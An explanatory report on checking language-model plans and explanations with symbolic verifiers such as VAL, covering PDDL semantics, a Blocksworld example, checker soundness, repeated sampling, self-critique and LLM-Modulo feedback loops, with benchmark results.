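# Language model plans and explanations checked by symbolic verifiers

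## What does a symbolic checker test in a plan or an explanation?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, such as the order in which a crane should load containers onto a ship. Programs called planners search for these sequences using a formal description of the task. Large language models (LLMs) can also write plans and explain them in ordinary language, but a plausible plan may include a step that can't be carried out, and a fluent explanation may rely on a false claim. A symbolic checker is a program that tests these plans and explanations against explicit formal rules, without using a language model in the test itself.

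Better models have not removed the need for a symbolic checker. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the strongest models solve about as many competition tasks as the best planners. They still ran every plan through a checker, because an LLM's plans are not guaranteed to work. Results are much weaker in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which covers four models on problems that take 2 to 30 actions. The models failed to reach the goal in most cases, and the most common failure was choosing an action that was impossible at that point.

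### States, actions and valid plans

The rules for testing a plan go back to STRIPS, a problem solver for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Earlier systems described actions with logical axioms and had the frame problem: they needed extra axioms for everything an action left unchanged, such as one stating that the boxes stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, avoided this by describing only what an action changes and treating everything else as unchanged. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete.

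The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), now the standard notation, keeps that convention. A committee wrote it for a planning competition in 1998. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes the language's purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, with no advice on which to choose. A PDDL task consists of a domain model, which lists the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and a separate task file, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

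In the simplest version of the language, the definitions run as follows.

- A fact is a statement about particular objects, such as on(a, b). A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Any fact missing from the set counts as false.
- An action has three sets of facts: its preconditions, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. Deletions and additions together are its effects.
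- An action is applicable in *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions. Taking it then gives the next state, *s′* = (*s* minus deleted facts) plus added facts. If the action is not applicable, there is no next state.
- A goal is a set of facts. A plan is valid if every action is applicable when its turn comes and the last state contains the goal.

*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definitions but also allows preconditions and goals that require a fact to be false. It also forbids actions that both add and delete the same fact. Without this ban, such a fact would end up true, because the update rule deletes facts before it adds them.

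### Two blocks on a table

Blocksworld is the field's standard example. A hand moves one block at a time, placing it on the table or on top of another block. *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) gives a PDDL version with four actions, but the example here needs only two of them.

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick-up(x) | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | clear(x), ontable(x), handempty | holding(x) |
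| stack(x, y) | holding(x), clear(y) | holding(x), clear(y) | clear(x), handempty, on(x, y) |

In the plain-English version of the rules that *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) uses as a prompt, a block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand has not picked it up.

Blocks a and b both lie on the table, and the goal is on(a, b). The starting state is

```
s0 = { ontable(a), ontable(b), clear(a), clear(b), handempty }
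```

Suppose a model proposes the single step stack(a, b). The checker looks up the action's two preconditions in s0 and finds clear(b) but not holding(a), because the hand is empty. The action is not applicable, so there is no next state and the plan fails at step 1. The plan looks fine to a person because the step describes exactly what should happen.

Now suppose the model proposes pick-up(a) and then stack(a, b). All three preconditions of pick-up(a) are in s0. The update deletes them and adds holding(a):

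```
s1 = { ontable(b), clear(b), holding(a) }
```

This time both preconditions of stack(a, b) are present. The update deletes holding(a) and clear(b) and adds three facts:

```
s2 = { ontable(b), clear(a), handempty, on(a, b) }
```

The goal holds in s2, so the plan is valid. A plan can also fail even if every step is possible. For example, pick-up(a) can be executed on its own, but it leaves the block in mid-air, so the plan doesn't reach the goal.

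Authors differ on whether to call a plan valid if it breaks no rule but misses the goal. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, use "valid" for any plan that breaks no rule and "successful" for one that also reaches the goal. When they sampled five answers from a model and took the majority, on a small grid with walls, 59% of the plans were valid in their sense and 45% reached the goal. In this report, "valid" means that a plan breaks no rule and reaches the goal.

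Validity in either sense does not measure quality. Picking b up, putting it down again and then building the tower is a valid plan with two useless steps. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), which compares plans from LLMs with plans from a formal search, suggests that this matters in practice. On tasks where the LLM never produced an invalid plan, the search still led by 9.8 percentage points. Those tasks are not a random sample, so the figure is only descriptive. But where the order of state changes mattered most, much of the gap came from plans that passed validation with extra or misordered steps.

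### VAL, and how far to trust it

The standard program for this test is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). It steps through a plan much as described above. It also handles continuously changing quantities and actions that take time. In planning work for the Beagle 2 Mars lander, for example, the battery charge had to stay above a minimum at every instant, not only at the start and end of an activity.

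How much VAL reports about a failed plan depends on the options set. With none, it reports only that the plan has failed. In verbose mode, it names the failing actions. A further option gives repair advice by listing the unsatisfied parts of the precondition. For the one-step plan, the advice would be to make holding(a) true. It would not mention pick-up(a), because VAL does not suggest which actions might achieve a condition.

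A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that breaks its rules. VAL is nearly sound, and most of the literature assumes that it is sound. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found that VAL could confuse two different facts that read the same without spaces, accepting (P O AOB) when an action needed (P OA OB). They used this bug to construct wrong plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action with no preconditions. None of this affected the competition problems, apart from 111 crashes, and they reported the bugs. They also wrote their own validator and proved, in the theorem prover Isabelle, that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. The proof does not cover the code that reads in the files.

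A bigger limitation is that the formal problem may not match what the user meant. Suppose a user asks for a on top of b, and a model turns the request into PDDL but writes the goal as on(b, a). The plan pick-up(b), stack(b, a) is then valid, and any sound checker will accept it, even though it builds the tower upside down. Translating ordinary language into a formal notation is called formalisation, and a formalisation is faithful if it keeps the meaning of the text. VAL cannot test faithfulness because it has no access to the user's sentence.

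### Three explanations of the same plan

Someone looks at the valid plan and asks why its second step, stack(a, b), is possible. A model might give any of these answers:

- Picking up a put it in the hand, and a block has to be in the hand before it can go on another.
- Block b is standing on the table.
- The hand had been holding a since before the plan began.

An explanation is logically valid if its stated facts and the premise together entail the conclusion, meaning that the conclusion must be true if they are. Here the premise is the rule for stack and the fact that b is clear. The answer about picking up a supplies the missing precondition, so the conclusion follows. The remark about the table supplies nothing that stack requires, so the conclusion does not follow. The claim that the hand had been holding a all along is false, but it still entails the conclusion, because stack requires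 only a held block and a clear target.

An explanation is faithful to the record if it states only what the plan, proof or solver output contains. Here the record is the list of states s0, s1 and s2, together with the action rules, and the checker tests an explanation by looking up its claims there. Holding(a) is in s1, as required by the answer about picking up a. Ontable(b) is in all three states. Holding(a) is missing from s0, which is how the checker detects the false answer.

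| Explanation | Entails that stack(a, b) is possible | Facts are in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up a put it in the hand | yes | yes |
| b is standing on the table | no | yes |
| The hand held a from the start | yes | no |

A program that looks up facts will therefore accept a true but irrelevant one, unless it also checks that the fact is among the preconditions of the step. An entailment test can also accept bad explanations, depending on the choice of premise. If the premise contains the whole starting state and both action rules, it entails the conclusion on its own. The remark about the table then passes, because in classical logic adding a fact never invalidates an entailment. The false answer passes too, because it contradicts the premise, and anything follows from a contradiction. A good test of an explanation therefore also has to check that its facts are consistent with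 the premise and that the argument needs them.

Neither column of the table shows how the model arrived at its plan. An explanation is faithful to the process if it reports what led the model to its answer. Perhaps the model reproduced a pattern common in its training text, pick up and then stack, and composed the sentence about the hand afterwards. That sentence would be logically valid and faithful to the record, but unfaithful to the process. If instead the plan would have changed without the prompt's line about b being on the table, the answer that looks irrelevant would be the better report of what the model did. Kumar and Cohen, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023), note that the reasoning a model writes out before an answer need not reflect its underlying computation. A symbolic checker cannot test whether an explanation is faithful to the process, because it has only the text and the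 rules. Evidence about the process has to come from experiments on the model.

### The loop

Joining a model to a checker usually means some version of this procedure:

```
feedback = none
repeat at most B times:
    candidate = generate(problem, feedback)
    verdict   = check(rules, candidate)
    if verdict is "accept":
        return candidate
    feedback = diagnosis from verdict    (may be empty)
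return "no accepted candidate"
```

With the two blocks, the first round might produce stack(a, b) and the diagnosis "step 1: holding(a) is false", and the second round might produce the valid plan. Howey and colleagues described the same cycle in 2004, before LLMs, with a human planner who wrote a plan, revised it on VAL's advice and submitted it again.

Current systems add other steps to this basic check. In *GAVEL* (2026), the checker lists impossible actions, unmet goals and safety violations separately. A repair routine then tries edits that follow directly from the action rules. For example, if a robot is too far from an object to grasp it, the routine inserts a step that moves the robot closer. The system sends the problem back to the language model only when no such edit exists. It also limits calls to the model, keeps a list of plans already tried so that repairs don't repeat them,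 and saves the best plan so far, because a later edit can make a plan worse.

If the checker is sound, the loop never outputs an invalid plan, however bad the generator is. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) bases its LLM-Modulo framework, a loop of this kind with several checkers, on this guarantee. Completeness, the property of finding a solution whenever one exists, depends on the generator. If each attempt is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of success within *B* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*. With *p* = 0.2 and five attempts, that is 67%. With *p* = 0, it is zero for any number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may repeat its mistake and feedback is supposed to change the odds, but the loop still cannot succeed if the generator never proposes a valid plan.

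If the procedure ends with "no accepted candidate", that therefore does not mean that no plan exists. The models in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* rarely recognised impossible tasks and spent their effort trying to solve them. Adding a plan validator to the loop would not have helped with that, because showing that a task is impossible takes a different tool.

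### Kinds of checker

A plan validator such as VAL takes one finished plan and tests it.

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. It could establish, for example, that no one-step plan achieves on(a, b). An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain numbers and other structured data, so the rules can include weights or deadlines. When constraints conflict, both kinds of solver can often return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that cannot all hold. This core can also serve as the record for an explanation. In a manufacturing example from *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026), a solver found that a requested depth of 2 mm was outside a drilling module's range of 5 to 10 mm, and a language model described the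 conflict in a sentence and proposed 5 mm. A single core may not include every conflict. In one test case, a second conflict was found only after the first was repaired.

A model checker (the "model" is a model of a system, not a language model) explores the states a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds throughout. With two blocks, a and b, there are only five reachable states: both on the table, a in the hand, b in the hand, a on b, and b on a. The checker could go through all five and confirm that the hand never holds two blocks at once.

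A theorem prover checks a proof, which can cover infinitely many cases, such as towers of any height. In Isabelle and Lean, two widely used provers, every proof must pass a check by a small core program called the kernel. Abdulaziz and Lammich note that a bug in the large body of tools around the kernel can therefore make a proof fail but cannot cause a false theorem to be accepted.

### Where a checker can act

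The simplest place is the finished output. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL in this way, discarding every plan that failed.

A checker can also act while the model is writing. In s0 only two actions are applicable, pick-up(a) and pick-up(b), so a filter that hides all the others prevents the model from writing the failing one-step plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* recommends validators for this purpose. The filter guarantees legal steps, but a model could still keep picking up b and putting it down until the budget ran out.

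If the model writes the formal problem and leaves the planning to a solver, the checker tests the problem itself. It can catch an undeclared predicate or an object of the wrong type. A goal reversed from on(a, b) to on(b, a) would pass both tests.

Stein and colleagues had a model write a program that produces a plan for any task in a domain, along with a proof that the program always works. Lean checks the proof once, and that check covers every task that meets the stated conditions.

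Finally, a checker can be used before the model is given a task. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on VAL's feedback about individual steps, which either labeled a step valid or invalid or explained which preconditions failed. Kumar and Cohen used a checker to collect corrected examples for the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Their model then solves new problems without a checker, which takes less computation but no longer guarantees that plans follow the rules. On the small grid, 11% of the plans still broke a rule.

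## What does a sound checker add to a model that plans alone?

Language models did badly in the first tests of their planning, though those results are now out of date. In 2023 a group at Arizona State University released PlanBench, which became a common planning benchmark. Its Blocksworld tasks are small, with at most 5 blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) found that GPT-4 solved 40% of 100 such tasks. It solved 4% in an obfuscated domain, where unrelated words replace the meaningful names. "LLMs can't plan" became a slogan and appeared in the title of the position paper that proposed LLM-Modulo.

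### How well models plan now

Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. The tasks are far bigger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Three classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, had won one of the competition's tracks.

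The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each system solved. In the obfuscated versions, random strings replace every name, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
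| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, and none once the names were gone.

A lead of 11 tasks is small when each model had a single attempt, so I read the top totals as roughly level. The results differ much more by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in domains that repeat the same pattern of actions, such as Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) and Spanner. The planner solved about twice as many tasks in Rovers (coordinating several planetary vehicles).

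Researchers obfuscate a domain by scrambling its names to find out whether a model works from the rules or from familiar words. But Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it consistently identified the original domain from structure alone in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid) and Transport, though never in the other four domains. Recognition doesn't seem to explain the scores, however. With obfuscation, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and also seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141).

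The language models need far more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Classical planners also keep a decisive advantage when the user wants the shortest plan, though this experiment did not ask for shortest plans.

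Results for other recent models are uneven. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), Claude 4.6 solved between 56.1% and 97.9% of the tasks in each of three domains, and GPT-5.2 solved between 6.2% and 64.2%. Success at direct planning dropped sharply in Blocksworld, which is odd because the older GPT-5 solved 21 of 45 Blocksworld tasks in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. The prompt and the amount of reasoning may matter as much as the model version.

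Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and nothing in a failed plan marks it as a failure. Models also rarely decline to answer. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, the four models could answer that a task had no solution. They gave that answer once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, although most of those attempts failed. On tasks that had no solution, they gave it in 32 of 360 attempts.

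VAL supplies the missing label, marking each plan as valid or invalid, so a user can safely combine different planners. If a user ran both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu on the 360 standard tasks and kept any plan that VAL accepted, the pair would solve at least 279, which is the sum of the better score in each domain.

### Sampling until a plan passes

The simplest way to use a checker with a single model is filtering, where the model is asked for new plans until the checker accepts one. If the guesses are independent and each is valid with probability *p*, the success rate after *k* guesses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the formula given earlier for the loop. Ten guesses give a success rate of 99.4% when *p* = 0.4, but reaching 99% takes 90 guesses when *p* = 0.05.

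Stechly and colleagues measured how far this gets GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Besides the two versions of Blocksworld, they used Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers arithmetically to make 24, and graph colouring, where no two connected points of a network may share a colour. Each domain had 100 instances. They compared several ways of using the model:

- In self-critique, GPT-4 judged its own answers and wrote the criticism that went into the next prompt.
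- With checker feedback, a sound program did the judging (VAL for the planning domains). GPT-4 then saw its earlier attempts with a bare verdict, with the first error or with all the errors, for up to 15 rounds.
- In repeated sampling, GPT-4 saw the same prompt every time, and the checker picked out any valid answer.
- Self-consistency used no checker and took the most common of 15 answers.

| Percentage solved | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld |
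|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Checker, bare verdict | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Checker, first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Checker, all errors | not tested | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, 15 guesses | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Repeated sampling, 25 guesses | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Self-consistency, 15 guesses | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-consistency and repeated sampling can both draw 15 answers, so the difference between them comes from the checker. In Blocksworld, self-consistency's majority vote scored 42%, hardly better than a single answer, while sampling with VAL as the checker scored 68%. A vote can only find answers that the model gives often, whereas a sound checker can find a valid answer that appears only once. This helps when correct answers are rare, as they were for many of the maths problems in *Large Language Monkeys*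 (2024), which drew 10,000 answers to each problem.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Results in three of their domains fit that conclusion, but in Blocksworld the score rose from 60% to 87% when VAL reported the first error instead of only whether the plan was valid. A gap that large on 100 tasks is very unlikely to be due to chance, and they understate it in their summary.

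Their numbers also allow a test of the formula. The predictions below put the single-answer score in place of *p*.

| Percentage solved | Predicted, 15 guesses | Measured, 15 guesses | Predicted, 25 guesses | Measured, 25 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 54 | 28 | 72 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 93 | 40 | 99 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | over 99.9 | 68 | over 99.9 | 72 |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 46 | 9 | 64 | 14 |

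The formula overestimates the score by a wide margin in every case because some problems are much harder than others, so a single *p* doesn't describe them all. The guesses probably don't influence one another, since GPT-4 saw a fresh copy of the same prompt each time. If problem *i* has its own success rate *p*ᵢ, the expected score is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over the problems. That average can never exceed the formula's value for the average *p*, and it is much lower when the rates vary widely, because extra guesses add very little on problems that the model solves easily or almost never solves.

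A crude split of the tasks into two groups fits the Blocksworld figures quite well. Suppose GPT-4 never solves 30% of the tasks and has a 57% chance of solving each of the others on each guess. It would then score 40% with one guess and 70% with either 15 or 25. The measured scores were 68% with 15 guesses and 72% with 25.

Real tasks vary more gradually in difficulty than that. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the shape of the curve to problems with success rates close to zero. With enough of these, the failure rate after *k* guesses falls roughly as *k*^(−α) instead of exponentially. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that halving the failures then takes 2^(1/α) times as many guesses. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 failed on 60% of tasks with one guess, 32% with 15 and 28% with 25, which suggests an α of about 0.25. Getting from 28% to 14% would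 therefore take 16 times as many guesses, or about 400. Three points can't establish a power law, though, and 400 guesses might not be enough if GPT-4 never solves some of the tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues allowed only one attempt per task, so their results don't show how far repeated sampling would take the strongest models.

### What an unsound checker costs

All of this assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. A checker's false positive rate, *F*, is the share of invalid plans that it accepts, and its false negative rate, *N*, is the share of valid plans that it rejects.

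For each plan that the model proposes, the chance that it is valid and accepted is *p*(1 − *N*). The chance that it is invalid and accepted anyway is (1 − *p*)*F*. The share of accepted plans that are valid is therefore

*p*(1 − *N*) / [*p*(1 − *N*) + (1 − *p*)*F*]

For a sound checker *F* is zero, so the share is 100% and false negatives only waste guesses.

Stechly and colleagues measured both rates for GPT-4 as a checker on 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 18.55% of the invalid ones and rejected 15.48% of the valid ones. With *p* = 0.4, the calculation runs:

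```
valid and accepted:    0.4 × 0.8452 = 0.338
invalid and accepted:  0.6 × 0.1855 = 0.111
share valid:           0.338 / (0.338 + 0.111) = 75%
```

A quarter of the accepted plans would be invalid. Sampling more plans doesn't lower that share, because every accepted plan comes from the same mixture of valid and invalid ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that false positives limit accuracy however much computing is used. Its experiments used programming tasks, where unit tests serve as the checker and miss some bugs. The best number of attempts was often below 10, because beyond that point the harm from false positives outweighed the benefit of more correct programs.

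The same calculation gives 29% for Game of 24, 19% for obfuscated Blocksworld and 11% for graph colouring. The obfuscated Blocksworld result is surprising because GPT-4 accepted only 0.5% of the invalid plans there. But it also rejected 97% of the valid ones, and few plans were valid to begin with. The 19% is a rough estimate because it rests on five accepted plans. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of the correct answers and 6.5% of the wrong ones. An answer it approved was therefore less likely to be correct than one it rejected, which helps explain why self-critique lowered the score from 16% to 2%.

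Even the 75% for Blocksworld is too high, because it again treats all tasks as equally hard. In the workshop paper that preceded this work, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested an actual loop in which GPT-4 proposed and judged Blocksworld plans for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 approved 92 of its 100 final plans, but only 54 of those 92 (59%) were valid. With VAL as the judge, the loop solved 88% of the tasks.

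GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid final plans, a false positive rate of 84%. The loop can account for most of the difference between that rate and 18.55%. On a task that GPT-4 never solves, each round is another chance to accept a bad plan. At 18.55% per round, the chance of accepting one within 15 rounds is 1 − 0.8145^15, or 95%. Combined with the crude split into impossible and easier tasks, these rates predict that 61% of the approved plans would be valid, close to the 59% that Valmeekam and colleagues measured. The mechanism seems right, but I wouldn't put much weight on so close a match, since feedback also changes what the model proposes.

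It also means that the errors are concentrated on the hardest problems, where a user most needs the checker. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts re-marked answers that had passed an automatic check, they found a larger share of wrong answers on problems that had needed more samples.

Running an unreliable checker several times and taking a majority vote removes random errors, but it can make the results worse when the checker tends to accept the same wrong answers. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of the answers are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones. Most of the wrong answers pass three checks out of four. With a single check, 56% of the accepted answers are correct. With unlimited votes, the figure falls to 50%, because a wrong answer that passes most of its checks is now always accepted.

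Language models used as checkers tend to have blind spots of this kind. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the problem, reports that they are biased towards accepting answers. One model checking maths answers had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Llama-3-70B accepted replies consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 80.6% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted them 6.0% of the time.

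### Can newer models check their own plans?

GPT-4 was a poor checker, but later models are much better. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested models from October 2024. In their loop, the model writes a plan, judges it and tries again with its earlier failures in the prompt, up to ten times. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro are below, next to those for the same loop with VAL as the judge.

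| Percentage solved | No check | Self-critique | VAL in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 22.3 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder tasks | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |

For the smaller Blocksworld tasks and the obfuscated ones, the model took the majority of five votes on each plan. Voting added about four points on the smaller tasks. With a similar method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2, a smaller open model, did not improve in Blocksworld.

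Better models partly explain why self-critique worked here and not for Stechly and colleagues, but the instructions also mattered a great deal. The successful prompt contained the PDDL domain model and told Gemini to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them and write out the next state, as VAL does. On a separate set of Blocksworld tasks, this prompt scored 79.5%. The score was 74.4% without the domain model and 64.0% without either the domain model or the step-by-step procedure. When Bohnet and colleagues simply asked for a chain of thought about the plan, the score was 57.5%, barely above the 56.1% for a first answer.

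The notation also affected how much self-critique helped. With the older critique prompts from Stechly and colleagues and tasks in plain English, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score only from 18.5% to 19.2%. With PDDL and written-out reasoning, the same prompts raised it from 39.2% to 65.0%.

A critic without a sound checking procedure does little. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* tried four non-reasoning models with a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed every action before the agent took it. On solvable tasks, impossible actions ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it. The critic's main effect was to raise the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 0.6% to 15%.

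In the Blocksworld tasks with 3 to 5 blocks, the loop with VAL solves slightly more tasks than the self-critique loop (91.5% against 89.3%), and VAL also identifies the 8.5% that remain unsolved. Self-critique leaves 10.7% unsolved, and since its most frequent error was false positives, the model will have approved many of those failed plans.

GPT-5 is better again. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave it plans from PlanBench and asked whether each was valid. It was right 99.59% of the time at a low reasoning setting. GPT-4o was right 80.37% of the time, mostly because it rejected about a third of the valid plans. (GPT-5 did slightly worse, at 95.89%, when it translated the plan into a formal model for a model checker to test.)

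Their figures imply that GPT-5 accepts about 0.5% of invalid plans. If 40% of a model's proposals are valid, more than 99% of the plans GPT-5 accepts will be valid too, which is good enough for many purposes. If the task is so hard that only 1% of proposals are valid, that share falls to 68%. PlanBench plans are also short. A validator applies the same test at every step of a long plan, but it's not clear that a language model does.

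*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones in domains where actions never make a fact false, and in a class of "well-formed" domains that includes many of the classical ones. The proof does not extend to STRIPS planning in general.

Progress in checking plans also doesn't carry over to every related skill. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models on eight kinds of planning question in 13 domains. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93.1% of the plan-validation questions but only 6.9% of the questions about which actions can ever become possible. Huang and colleagues argue that these draw on two separate abilities. Following a plan step by step improves with bigger models and longer reasoning, while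 surveying everything that could happen hardly improves. If they're right, this would explain why a model that checks plans well may still not notice that a task has no solution.

They also found that a model's internal activity carries more information about validity than its stated judgements do. A simple classifier, trained on the internal states of Qwen3.5 models of several sizes, was 66% accurate at judging whether a candidate answer was valid. The models' own stated judgements averaged 50%. Some sign of a wrong answer may therefore be present in a model's internal states but missing from its output, though 66% accuracy is far too low to replace a checker.

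Bohnet and colleagues defend self-critique by arguing that a perfect external checker is unrealistic for most planning tasks of interest. That's a fair point for a task like planning a holiday itinerary in ordinary language. But their critique prompt included the PDDL domain model and the task, which together with the plan are all that VAL needs. When the rules are already written in PDDL, there is little reason to use the model's critique of its own plan as the final check.

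## Does it help to tell the model what was wrong?

When a checker rejects a plan, a system can discard the diagnosis and prompt the model for a new plan, or include the diagnosis in the next prompt and have the model correct the old one. Including the diagnosis makes the prompts longer, so it is only worthwhile if corrected plans are valid more often than new ones.

### How a feedback loop works

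The best-known design is LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues proposed. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, built a version for TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person on $1,400. Their loop has six steps:

1. A prompt generator combines the request with instructions, sample plans and data on flights, restaurants and rooms.
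2. The language model writes a plan.
3. A reformatter turns the plan into a notation that programs can read. In this system a language model does the reformatting.
4. A bank of critics tests the plan. A format critic goes first, because the others can't read a malformed plan. Each of the others covers one matter, such as the budget or the room type.
5. A "metacontroller" merges the complaints into a single critique and adds it to the original prompt.
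6. The model writes a new plan, and the loop repeats until every critic accepts or the budget of ten rounds runs out.

In one published example, GPT-4o-mini booked the Myrtle Beach traveller into a room whose minimum stay was longer than the planned stay, and chose a breakfast for day 3 that failed the check against the data. The next prompt listed both faults.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe critics that give different amounts of detail, from a bare "try again" to a message with one error, a message with all the errors, or a constructive critique that also suggests a replacement for part of the plan. People help write the domain model once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they stay out of the loop of prompting and checking. Having a person prompt the model until the plan is right would take time, and the person may supply the answer without noticing.

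The design separates hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints determine whether a plan is correct, such as whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within budget, and a program can check them soundly. Soft constraints cover style, preferences and how easy the plan is for a person to understand. A language model may judge the soft constraints, but the system's guarantee comes only from the critics that check the hard ones.

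Whether a program can enforce a requirement depends on whether someone has written an exact rule for it. For example, a program can enforce a request for varied restaurants, even though it sounds like a matter of taste, because TravelPlanner includes code that tests for variety. The critics test the reformatter's translation and not the original plan, so passing their tests doesn't guarantee that the original plan meets the requirements.

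### Travel and scheduling tests from 2024

Gundawar, Verma and colleagues ran their system on 180 travel requests in April and May 2024. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues then tried newer models and added three scheduling tasks: ordering visits to several cities, meeting as many friends as possible in a day, and finding a free slot in several calendars. The table compares a single answer with up to ten rounds of the loop. All three models are much weaker than current ones.

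| Percentage solved (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning, 180 tasks | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| City trips, 1,600 tasks | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting friends, 1,000 tasks | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar slots, 1,000 tasks | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

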